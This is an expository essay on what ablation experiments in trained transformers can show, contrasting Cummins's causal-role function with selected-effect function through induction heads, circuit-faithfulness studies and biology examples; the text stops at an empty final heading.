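# Causal-role and selected-effect function in trained neural networks: what ablation can show

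## Ablation, gradient descent and two meanings of "what it is for"

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. One standard experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off one part of a network and see which abilities suffer. If the network gets worse at repeating earlier text, they may report that the part is "for" copying.

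Biologists also say what parts are for, such as that the heart is for pumping blood and the kidney is for filtering it. Philosophers of biology have argued since at least the 1970s over what such statements mean, and two answers have lasted. A part's function may be what it contributes now to something the whole system can do, or it may be the past effect that explains why the part is there. Both answers can be applied to neural networks, but this requires some knowledge of how a network comes to have parts.

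### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each stage affects the next. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights change only during training. In what follows, a finished model is a network whose weights have stopped changing and which researchers study without its training record.

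A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 nats, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The aim of training is to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

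The weights start out random. At each step the training program takes a small batch of text, computes the loss, and then computes the gradient, a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight went up slightly and all the others stayed put. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

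Suppose a weight is 0.500, its gradient entry is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The new weight is 0.500 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.480. If the entry were −2, the new weight would be 0.520. Large-scale training refines this rule but keeps the same principle, and the program repeats the step many times on fresh batches.

The rule has no term for copying, grammar or any other ability. A network's abilities come from repeating this step many times on particular text. For example, when a passage repeats a name, the gradient pushes towards weights that make the repetition easier to predict, because they lower the loss on that passage. The training pressure on a part of the network is the portion of the loss, together with the examples behind it, whose gradient pushes that part to form or persist.

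### Attention heads and the induction head

Most large language models are transformers, a design in which each token position carries its own list of numbers from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

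Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues write the output of a head at position *i* as

output at *i* = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, and A_ij is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The shares add up to one. They come from a matching process: the head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each available position, and attention goes mostly where the two match. The matrices W_V and W_O, which are among the network's weights, fix what information moves and in what form it arrives. Where a head attends and what it carries over are therefore separate matters. The heads in a layer also run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream, so a researcher can take away one head's contribution and leave the rest of the layer as it was.

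The induction head is the best-known example, and it depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a sequence begins A B and later reaches A again. At B's position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and adds to the residual stream the information that this token was A. When A recurs, the induction head forms a query from it and compares that query with keys that carry information about each position's *preceding* token. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B rather than to the first A. It then copies B's identity into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit for B as the next token.

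A single head could not do this, because its attention depends only on the tokens at the two positions it compares, and B by itself contains no information about what came before it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models with two attention layers but not in models with one. They also ran a two-layer model on a random string of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. The mechanism therefore does not depend on having learned which words tend to follow which.

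In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test that works on models too large to analyse by hand. A head counts as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Both criteria concern present behaviour, so a head could meet them whatever the reason training produced it.

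### Ablation as an experiment

A component is any part of a network that researchers can single out and alter, whether a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of activations or a circuit made of several such parts. To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, and then to measure the change in behaviour. In the formal terms of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, an intervention of this kind swaps the rule that normally fixes a variable's value for a constant and leaves every other rule in the system alone. The result is a difference between two runs:

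effect of ablation = score with the component replaced − score of the intact network

An ablation experiment requires choosing a component, a replacement for its output, a set of inputs and a score. Olsson and colleagues ablated single attention heads, replacing each head's output with a vector of zeros, and used 10,000 passages of 512 tokens each as inputs. Their score measured in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as a model has more preceding text, as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. After a short early period of training, intact models with more than one layer have a loss roughly 0.4 nats lower at the later token. They also fixed later heads' attention patterns at the values recorded in the intact run, so that removing a head altered what later heads carried but not where they attended.

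In small models built from attention layers alone, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads appeared to improve the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that the context and the model's ordinary knowledge can often predict the same token, so when damage weakens the ordinary knowledge, the context has more left to contribute. A head's measured effect therefore depends partly on the score used to measure it. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models.

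*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, treats a drop in performance after an ablation as evidence that the component is causally necessary for the behaviour. The drop alone does not show what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same drop may fit several different accounts of the component's job.

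### Two readings of "this head is for copying"

Olsson and colleagues compare their method to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable a gene and learn about its function from what goes wrong. The comparison is fair, and "function" has the same ambiguity here as it does in biology.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, which doctors find useful. A heart that stops will do neither, but only the pumping helps to explain why hearts exist. In *Teleological Explanations*, Zerella (2025) sets out the argument that pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, and so led to today's hearts, while thumping contributed nothing. The sound is a by-product, which means it is present because it came along with something else, not because of its own effects.

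A part's causal-role function, a notion that goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins, is what the part now contributes to some chosen capacity of the system containing it. Its selected-effect function is the past effect that explains, through a selection process, why the part exists or persists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes a pluralist position on which biology may need both notions, because explaining why a trait is present is a different task from explaining what it contributes to a complex capacity.

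The sentence "this head is for copying" can be a claim about causal role or about selected effects. As a claim about causal role, it means that the head helps the model, as it now stands, to predict repeated text, and ablation bears directly on that. As a claim about selected effects, it means that the head is there because copying lowered the loss during training. This historical claim could be false of a head that copies perfectly well. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 40-layer model that pass the copying test on random tokens and also do other things. One attends to matching words across English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "March fish" or "purple snake" with a number after each, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Even a complete list of what the heads do now would not identify which effect, if any, accounts for their being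 there.

Interpretability researchers usually describe a component's function in terms of what it does now. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, explains a component's functional role without reference to training, as what causes it to activate, what happens after it has activated, or preferably both. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, thinks most of the field studies how a model works and neglects why it works that way, and that the "why" is needed to predict what the model will do in future.

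### What depends on the answer

Knowing how an unwanted behaviour arose can help people get rid of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI examined outputs from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes highly scored responses more likely, and compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

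Here training had rewarded the habit itself, so OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool, as a stopgap that changes the outputs but not their source. But the habit had also grown by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward never applied. Someone studying only those responses could have searched for a long time for a reward that favoured goblins there. OpenAI's evidence came from training records and concerns a behaviour, not a component.

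Induction heads offer a closer parallel to the heart's sound. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the stage of training at which induction heads form. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The loss penalises this mistake. It is most likely a by-product of copying, which helps far more often than it hurts. If so, there is little point in searching the training data for examples that reward misplaced repetition. A correction that acts only where the name changes might fix the mistake. Switching the heads off would probably fix it too, but would also remove most of what makes them useful.

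To choose between such remedies, researchers need to know what training favoured, but they often have only the finished model. The question is whether any ablation of that model can show what training selected a component for, or only what the component does now.

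## Causal-role function and what an ablation measures

Before the mid-1970s, most philosophers who wrote about function assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected this assumption. Cummins argued that biologists mention the heart's pumping to explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body, and that where hearts came from is a different question. Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, points out that on this account, the claim that the heart's function is to pump blood no longer tells us why some organisms have hearts. If ablation measures any kind of function, it should be causal-role function in this sense.

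### Functions as capacities in an analysis

Cummins's model is an assembly line. The line can turn out a finished product because each station can do some simpler job, and because the jobs happen in a certain order. To explain the line is to list the simpler capacities and the order that combines them, much as a flow chart does. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is the one that the explanation uses. In general form:

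x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis A of how s can ψ, if and only if x can φ in s, and A explains adequately how s can ψ, partly by citing x's capacity to φ.

For the induction head, s is the language model and ψ is predicting repeated text. The head's own capacity, φ, is prefix matching and copying, and the analysis A explains how this head and the earlier one together make the prediction possible.

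The definition does not require that the system would fail without the part, and Cummins argues against adding that requirement. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had analysed functions as necessary conditions, so that chlorophyll has the function of enabling photosynthesis because plants cannot photosynthesise without it. But a person with two healthy kidneys can lose the left one and still clear waste from the blood, and nobody concludes that the left kidney had no function. If biologists had at first known only of the left kidney, then on the necessity view anything they said about its function would have been false because of a second organ they had yet to find. Ablation tests whether a system needs a part, which is the condition Cummins rejected.

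### The effect as a difference of losses

Let c be a component, D a distribution of inputs, r the replacement for the component's output, and L the loss. Then

effect of ablating c = E[L(x; c set to r)] − E[L(x; c intact)]

where E is the average over inputs x from D. If the average loss rises from 2.10 to 2.35 nats, the effect is 0.25 nats, and a negative effect means that the model predicts better without the component.

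The experimenter makes all four of these choices, and they can greatly change the measured effect for the same network. Suppose a head lowers the loss by one nat on every token that repeats earlier text and does nothing elsewhere. If 2% of the tokens in the test set are such repeats, ablating the head raises the average loss by 0.02 nats per token, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. On sequences whose second half repeats the first, the increase is 0.5 nats per token.

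The loss, or whatever score replaces it, stands for Cummins's ψ, the capacity under analysis. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller 2024) shows how the choice of score can affect which components an analysis finds. Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues the list "1, 2, 3" with "4". Earlier researchers had traced this partly to a feature (a direction in activation space) in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. With the model's prediction as the score, nothing earlier in the network seemed to feed that feature. Mueller used the same method but changed the score to the activity of the feature itself, and found a chain of earlier features that respond to particular numbers, lists of numbers, or numbers in increasing order. These features have a causal role in activating the layer 3 feature, a capacity that the first analysis had not measured.

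### What to put in the component's place

Olsson and colleagues replaced a head's output with zeros. This zero ablation is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning for most components. If a component's output stays near some constant, later layers will have adapted to that constant, and zero ablation removes it as well as the variation around it. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss, so its average loss is never higher than that of zero or mean ablation on the same inputs.

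A toy component shows how far these can diverge. Suppose it outputs 3 on half of all inputs and 5 on the other half, and the loss is the squared difference between the value the later layers receive and the value they should have received. With the component intact, the loss is 0.

- Zero ablation gives (3² + 5²) / 2 = 17.
- Mean ablation sets the output to 4, which is off by 1 every time, and gives 1.
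- Resample ablation inserts the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, which gives 2.
- Optimal ablation also picks 4 and gives 1, because the mean happens to be the best constant for a squared error. With the loss of a language model, the two will usually differ.

In each case, the later layers lose the information about which half the input came from. The missing constant accounts for most of the 17.

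Mean ablation can fail too, because it can set neurons to a joint state that no input produces. Mueller repeats an example in which two neurons' joint activity always falls on a circle and their mean is at its centre.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affect published results. They examined tests that ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. If the circuit is right, the model should still do the task. Their main case was a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" after ablation, as a percentage of the gap in the intact model. The earlier researchers had reported a score of 87%.

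Miller and colleagues found lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and much higher scores when they cut the connections between components and left the components in place. The variant closest to the discoverers' hypothesis had a median well above 100%, and some other variants fell below zero. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher figures than averaging before taking the percentage. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed each used a different combination of settings.

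Which connections belong in a circuit depends on the type of ablation. Researchers examined this in small transformers whose weights come from a compiler rather than from training, so the algorithm is known in advance. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation of that connection changes nothing, and the circuit excludes it. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit must include it. Three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, had previously seemed to miss part of the true circuit. When measured against the correct circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

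The value that replaces a component's output helps to determine which capacity, Cummins's ψ, the experiment analyses. In the GPT-2 experiment, replacing the output with zeros tests the component's role in predicting the right name, including its role in predicting a name at all. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences tests only the component's role in picking the right name, given that a name comes next. A component can have a role in one of these capacities and not the other.

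### How finely to cut the network

Researchers also choose how to divide a network into components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two divisions in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. The coarse division treats each attention head and each MLP block as one component. (MLP blocks are the other main part of a transformer layer and work on each token position separately.) The fine division uses the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

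Li and Subramani estimated each component's importance on 1,000 examples of a task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate the result of swapping in activations from another input.

| | Heads and MLP blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | Single neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
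|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own and not another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits are stable from one example to the next, and for most of the tasks, ablating them does more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. By the usual standard, a researcher could publish any of these as "the circuit for" its task, but ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, and 14 of these are MLP blocks, which probably do work that every task needs. Addition is a partial exception, because ablating only the components that distinguish its circuit from another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

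The neuron circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tested features like those in Mueller's example, in one model, and these behaved much like neurons. The contrast between coarse and fine circuits held with both mean and zero ablation, so it seems more robust than the scores that Miller and colleagues examined. Cummins's definition allows an MLP block to have a role in six capacities at once, but ablating the block on one task would not justify calling it the component for that task.

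### When either component will do

The kidney example has a counterpart in networks. Suppose components A and B both respond to a repeated name, and a later component raises the probability of the right token from 0.25 to 0.5 if it gets a signal from either of them. The loss is about 0.69 nats with a signal and 1.39 without. The last column of the table gives the losses for a network in which the later component needs both signals.

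| Components left working | Loss if either is enough | Loss if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A only | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| B only | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Neither | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the "either" network, ablating A alone or B alone has no effect, but ablating both raises the loss by 0.69 nats. A researcher who tests one component at a time will wrongly conclude that both are useless. In the "both" network, ablating either component alone raises the loss by 0.69 nats, so adding the two effects gives twice what the pair contributes. Whether a component is necessary is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes. One way to divide the contribution between the components is to remove them in each possible order and average the increase in loss from removing each one. This gives A and B about 0.35 nats each in both networks. On Cummins's account, A and B both have functions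 in the "either" network, because a good explanation of how the network predicts the name has to cite what each of them can do.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller argues that interpretability methods systematically miss causes of this kind, and that some kinds of information may be more likely than others to be stored redundantly. If so, researchers will miss some kinds of information more often than others.

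How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same token, their effects usually add up, so ablating each one has a measurable effect. In a related pattern that does occur, a form of self-repair, a second component takes over only after the first is removed. Ablating components one at a time will reveal the first component but miss the second.

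Ablating components in groups would solve the problem in principle, but even the smallest model in Li and Subramani's comparison has 234 heads and MLP blocks, which make 27,261 pairs and about 10⁷⁰ possible groups. Mueller suggests supplementing ablation by switching components back on, which takes less computation. In the "either" network, if A and B are both off, restoring one of them lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69, revealing a contribution that ablating it alone misses. In the "both" network, restoring only one does nothing, but ablating one does reveal its contribution.

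Mueller's second problem is that the last step in a chain of causes may not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, in a network, ablating A may change B, and ablating B may change the output, while ablating A leaves the output unchanged. Mueller expects this to be common because so many paths run between any two components. A researcher who keeps only the components whose ablation changes the output will lose the early steps, as happened with the number features in Pythia. Keeping every local effect, however, would make the diagram too large to read.

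### Six functions for one part of the brain

Neuroscientists have run similar experiments for longer. They can now use light or drugs to switch chosen groups of neurons on or off in a living animal. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examines how they use the results to ascribe functions.

Mace's main case is the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory tagged the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice explored a new place. Later they reactivated those cells with light while the mice received foot shocks somewhere else. The mice froze when they were returned to the first place, although they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place and that the experiment had linked the memory to fear.

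Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. The cells might store the whole memory or only part of it. They might hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex, keep similar memories apart, complete a memory from a fragment, or play a supporting role that lets another structure do one of these things. Some of these functions are incompatible, such as storing a memory and indexing one stored elsewhere. The researchers settled on storage largely because earlier work had located memories in that region. The experiment switched cells on instead of removing them, so this ambiguity is not limited to ablation.

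Silencing experiments have somewhat narrowed the possible roles of the dentate gyrus. In a 2017 study that Mace discusses, Bernier and colleagues silenced it during training and found that mice needed it to acquire the fear memory. Silencing it later, when the mice returned to the place where they had been shocked, did not prevent recall. In another version of the task, some mice had previously visited a harmless place that resembled the dangerous one. Silencing the dentate gyrus made these mice freeze less in the dangerous place, and made mice without the earlier visit freeze more than normal in the harmless one. Both groups seemed to confuse the two places, which suggested that the dentate gyrus has a narrower role in recall, distinguishing between similar places.

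The progress came from varying the task so that rival candidates predicted different results. Mace calls this kind of reasoning subtractive analysis and prefers it to relying on earlier authorities. But researchers can use it only to choose among the candidates they bring to it, and Mace thinks they select these partly according to their own interests and current controversies.

Mace also stresses that neuroscientists cannot hold the rest of the brain constant while they alter one part. Interpretability researchers mostly can, because they can run the same input twice, freeze every other component, and read any intermediate value. This largely removes one of Mace's two difficulties, but someone still has to think of the six candidates.

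### Whether ablation fixes the causal role

An explanation is identifiable from a body of evidence if no rival explanation fits that evidence equally well. Single ablations are not enough to identify an explanation in this sense, because ablating A or B alone has zero effect both in the "either" network and in a network where A and B do nothing.

Group ablations would separate those two, but even a complete set of them on a fixed set of inputs would not always show what a component responds to. Mueller describes one component that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms, both of which help the model predict the names of countries. On questions that contain both kinds of term, ablating either component may have much the same effect, so the ablations would show only that each component matters for naming countries. Adding questions with geographical terms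 but no political ones, such as questions about rivers, would help distinguish the two.

Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. Li and Subramani compared the circuits that their two methods found for the same task. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the overlap was only 0.23 when the components were heads and MLP blocks. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks scored 0.56. Several circuits may explain a task about equally well. But both methods only estimate what a real intervention would do, and one or both may rank components badly. The compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied is better evidence because its algorithm is known, and even there the correct circuit depends on the replacement value.

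Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, draws a distinction that helps to locate the gap. The heart contracts, and this is something it does by itself. It also distributes oxygen, which it can do only because there are vessels, blood and lungs in the right arrangement. Craver calls the first an isolated description and the second a contextual one, and holds that a full account of a part's role needs both. (A third kind of description, which Craver calls constitutive, explains the contraction itself by the working of the muscle fibres.)

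An ablation provides evidence about what a component contributes to the network (its contextual description), but not about what it computes on its own (its isolated description). For induction heads, researchers drew the isolated description from attention patterns, logits and weights. Ablation alone therefore does not determine even a component's causal role. It can rule out some accounts of a component, and it does so best when researchers test inputs for which several accounts predict different results.

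### Too many functions, and no malfunctions

Critics of Cummins have long complained that his definition of function is too permissive. Clouds, for example, would have the function of watering crops. Weber observes that if physiologists wanted to explain the sounds of the circulation, the heart's function would be to make thumping noises.

Cummins anticipated the heart-sound case and answered that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ in kind from it, and the more complex the parts' organisation is. Analysing a loud noise into quieter noises scores low on all three criteria. Cummins admitted that this makes function a matter of degree. An analysis in terms of induction heads scores well, since matching and copying are much simpler than predicting text, and the result depends on two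 heads working in the right order.

Craver thinks these conditions list the symptoms of a good analysis without saying what makes it good. Craver's remedy is to limit Cummins's "systems" to mechanisms, whose parts act on one another in a particular arrangement in space and time. Each spoonful of gin in a glass contributes to the total volume, but the spoonfuls can trade places without changing anything, whereas the heart and the kidneys can't. The pair of heads behind induction passes this test because the second depends on information that the first has already written. Two heads that each add a little to the same logit are more like the spoonfuls of gin.

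This restriction excludes heaps and sums but not harmful capacities. Craver says that heart disease has mechanisms too. So an induction head has a role in the mistake about "Mrs Potter" as well as in the correct completion of "The Dursleys". This is more an advantage than a flaw for people who study neural networks, since they often want to know which components produce unwanted behaviour.

The drawback of Cummins's approach is that a head has a function only relative to what somebody chooses to explain. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues against Craver that if functions depend on a perspective, then so do the levels of a mechanism. Li and Subramani's results give that argument some support in neural networks, where heads, blocks and neurons yield different circuits and none of these is plainly the right unit.

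The complaint about malfunction is harder to answer. Cummins's definition gives a part a function only if the part can perform it. A heart too diseased to pump therefore lacks the function of pumping, so it cannot be said to fail at that function. Some defenders accept this and take "malfunction" to mean only that a part lacks a function that parts of its kind usually have. Another reply is that "can" does not specify the conditions under which the part must perform. With medication, a failing heart may still pump well enough to keep blood circulating, so its capacity to pump still explains the system's capacity to circulate blood.

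Both replies rely on a standard of normality, either for hearts in general or for hearts without medication, and Cummins's definition does not supply one. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists use a notion of normal, proper function to explain how bodies work. She argues that this notion differs from Cummins's and that selected functions can provide it.

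The same question arises for a head that copies correctly in English but attends to the wrong token in Finnish. Ablating it on Finnish text might well lower the loss, which would show that the head does harm there. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on what it is supposed to do, and the model's designers chose a loss but did not specify a function for the head. The standard could be how the head behaves in other languages, or it could be the effect that caused the head to form during training. The ablation formula has no term for that effect.

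## Selected-effect function and how biologists establish it

On selected-effect theories, a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped and this one exists partly as a result. Its function depends on what those earlier hearts did rather than on what it can do now, so its failure to pump counts as a malfunction.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three things that a theory of function should account for. First, functions differ from lucky accidents, so helping its owner breathe is a function of the nose but holding up glasses is not. Second, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform, as a broken arm does. Third, when the biologist Tim Caro and colleagues concluded in 2014 that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes.

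This kind of explanation is puzzling because stripes have to exist before they can deter anything. But it explains the stripes of today's zebras by what their ancestors' stripes did. Those stripes kept flies off, so striped zebras left more offspring than plainer ones, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

### From Wright's formula to Millikan's proper functions

The philosopher Larry Wright defended a theory of this kind in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Wright's formula in two lines. The function of X is Z if and only if

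- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) explains why earlier definitions were so much longer. Philosophers such as Carl Hempel held that an explanation must allow us to infer the thing explained. We cannot infer that hearts exist from the fact that they pump blood, however much detail we add. Wright required only that an explanation cite something that ruled out some of the alternatives or made them less likely.

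The formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and would wash away if it didn't. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so by the formula, holding it up would be the small rock's function. Wright later conceded another case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go. By the formula, his grip would have the function of letting electricity run through him. The formula also leaves little room for malfunction, since its first line requires X to have the effect Z.

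Most philosophers of biology credit Karen Neander (in 1983) and Ruth Millikan (in 1984) with the next step, requiring a process of selection. *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020) argues that Goblot, a French philosopher, took this step before them. Goblot pointed out in 1899 that blood cells take up carbon monoxide as well as oxygen, but physiologists call only the uptake of oxygen a function.

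Millikan's term is "proper function". As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly defines it, an item A has the proper function F if it meets one of two conditions:

- Direct: A is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that did F, partly because of properties that A shares with them through copying, and A exists because they did F.
- Derived: a device produced A, the device has F as its own proper function, and it normally brings about F by producing things like A.

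The heart's function is direct. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and this new pattern derives its function of concealment from the mechanism that produced it. If that mechanism goes wrong and turns the chameleon bright green on a brown branch, the pattern still has the function but fails to perform it. The rock in the stream has neither a direct nor a derived function.

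Millikan's main argument for looking at history is that present facts cannot explain why defective items belong in the same category as working ones. A can opener that won't open cans, for example, is still a can opener. Having the right shape isn't enough to put an item in a category, since driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. Average performance doesn't settle the matter either, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Saying that an item should work under normal conditions helps only if we can say what those conditions are, and they can't simply be the average ones. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, average conditions for mice would be close to a vacuum, and under those conditions the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. Millikan thinks normal conditions must be something like those in which the dispositions of earlier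 mice helped them survive.

This gives a possible answer about the attention head that copies correctly in English but attends to the wrong token in Finnish, assuming that training selects in the required sense. The head is malfunctioning if copying Finnish text was among the effects that led it to form. If the training data contained no Finnish, the head just has a limited range. Ablation would give the same result in both cases.

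Millikan accepts that an exact double of a person, assembled by chance a moment ago, would have a heart with no function. She adds that nothing like this has ever happened, and that complex, well-organised parts in the actual world always have the right kind of history. Their present properties are therefore a reliable sign that they have some proper function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. This does not settle which of a part's effects is its function.

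### How far back to look

Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gave the theory an influential wording. It defines an organ's proper function as what organs of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. The definition doesn't limit how long ago this selection happened, so a penguin's flippers would have the function of flight, because selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

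Godfrey-Smith's solution is to count only recent selection. A trait's functions are the effects that have led selection to maintain it in the recent past, whatever first established it. This also preserves the distinction that students of animal behaviour draw between what a behaviour is for and how it evolved. Another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, defined "recent" as a period long enough for harmful mutations to have degraded the trait if it had been useless.

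Schwartz (1999) objects in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that biologists seldom know what recent selection has done. Selection needs heritable differences that affect survival or reproduction, and a vital trait may have varied too little for selection to act on it. Even when variation exists, selection may maintain the trait for some other effect. Suppose a mutation makes a bird's feathers worse for both flight and warmth. If the chicks that carry it die of cold before they can fly, selection is maintaining good feathers for warmth, although adult birds depend on them for flight.

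Schwartz proposes two requirements in place of one. Selection must have favoured the trait for the effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and the trait must recently have helped its bearers survive and reproduce by having that effect. Godfrey-Smith prefers to accept the risk that many statements about function are false if traits mostly persist through inertia.

The dispute matters for any system whose parts outlast the conditions that produced them. A neural network component might form early in training because it lowers the loss in one way, and persist because it later lowers the loss in another way. There would then be two correct answers to the question of what training selected it for.

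### Selection of and selection for

Natural selection retains whole organisms, but only some of their traits affect survival and reproduction. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced two terms for this distinction in a 1984 book and defined them again in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

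Sober uses a child's toy to illustrate the difference between selection of and selection for. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as containing balls of various sizes and colours, and four platforms with holes that get narrower from the top platform to the bottom one. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls reach the bottom. Suppose that all the smallest balls, and no others, are green. There is then selection of green balls, but only because there is selection for being small.

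Someone who looked only at the balls at the bottom would find that they were all small and green, but could not tell which property had got them there. They could find out by measuring the holes, or by adding a large green ball and a small red one and shaking the toy again.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that when two traits always occur together in nature, there may be no fact about which one was selected for. Nature has no intentions, and Fodor thought there were no general laws about which traits are fitter, so nothing would make one answer true. Sober replies that causes do. A ball's colour has no effect on whether it fits through a hole, and insecticide kills some insects because they lack resistance. Fodor conceded that the toy sorts by shape or size because of how it works, and it is hard to see why mechanisms in nature could not likewise determine which trait was selected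 for.

Selection for a trait can also leave the population unchanged. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses another of Sober's examples, in which type A organisms are more vulnerable to disease and type B organisms to predators. Suppose disease kills 30 of every 100 As and predators kill 10, and the numbers are reversed for the Bs. Then 60 of each type survive, so neither becomes more common. There has been strong selection for resisting disease and for escaping predators, but counting the survivors would not reveal it.

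### By-products and co-option

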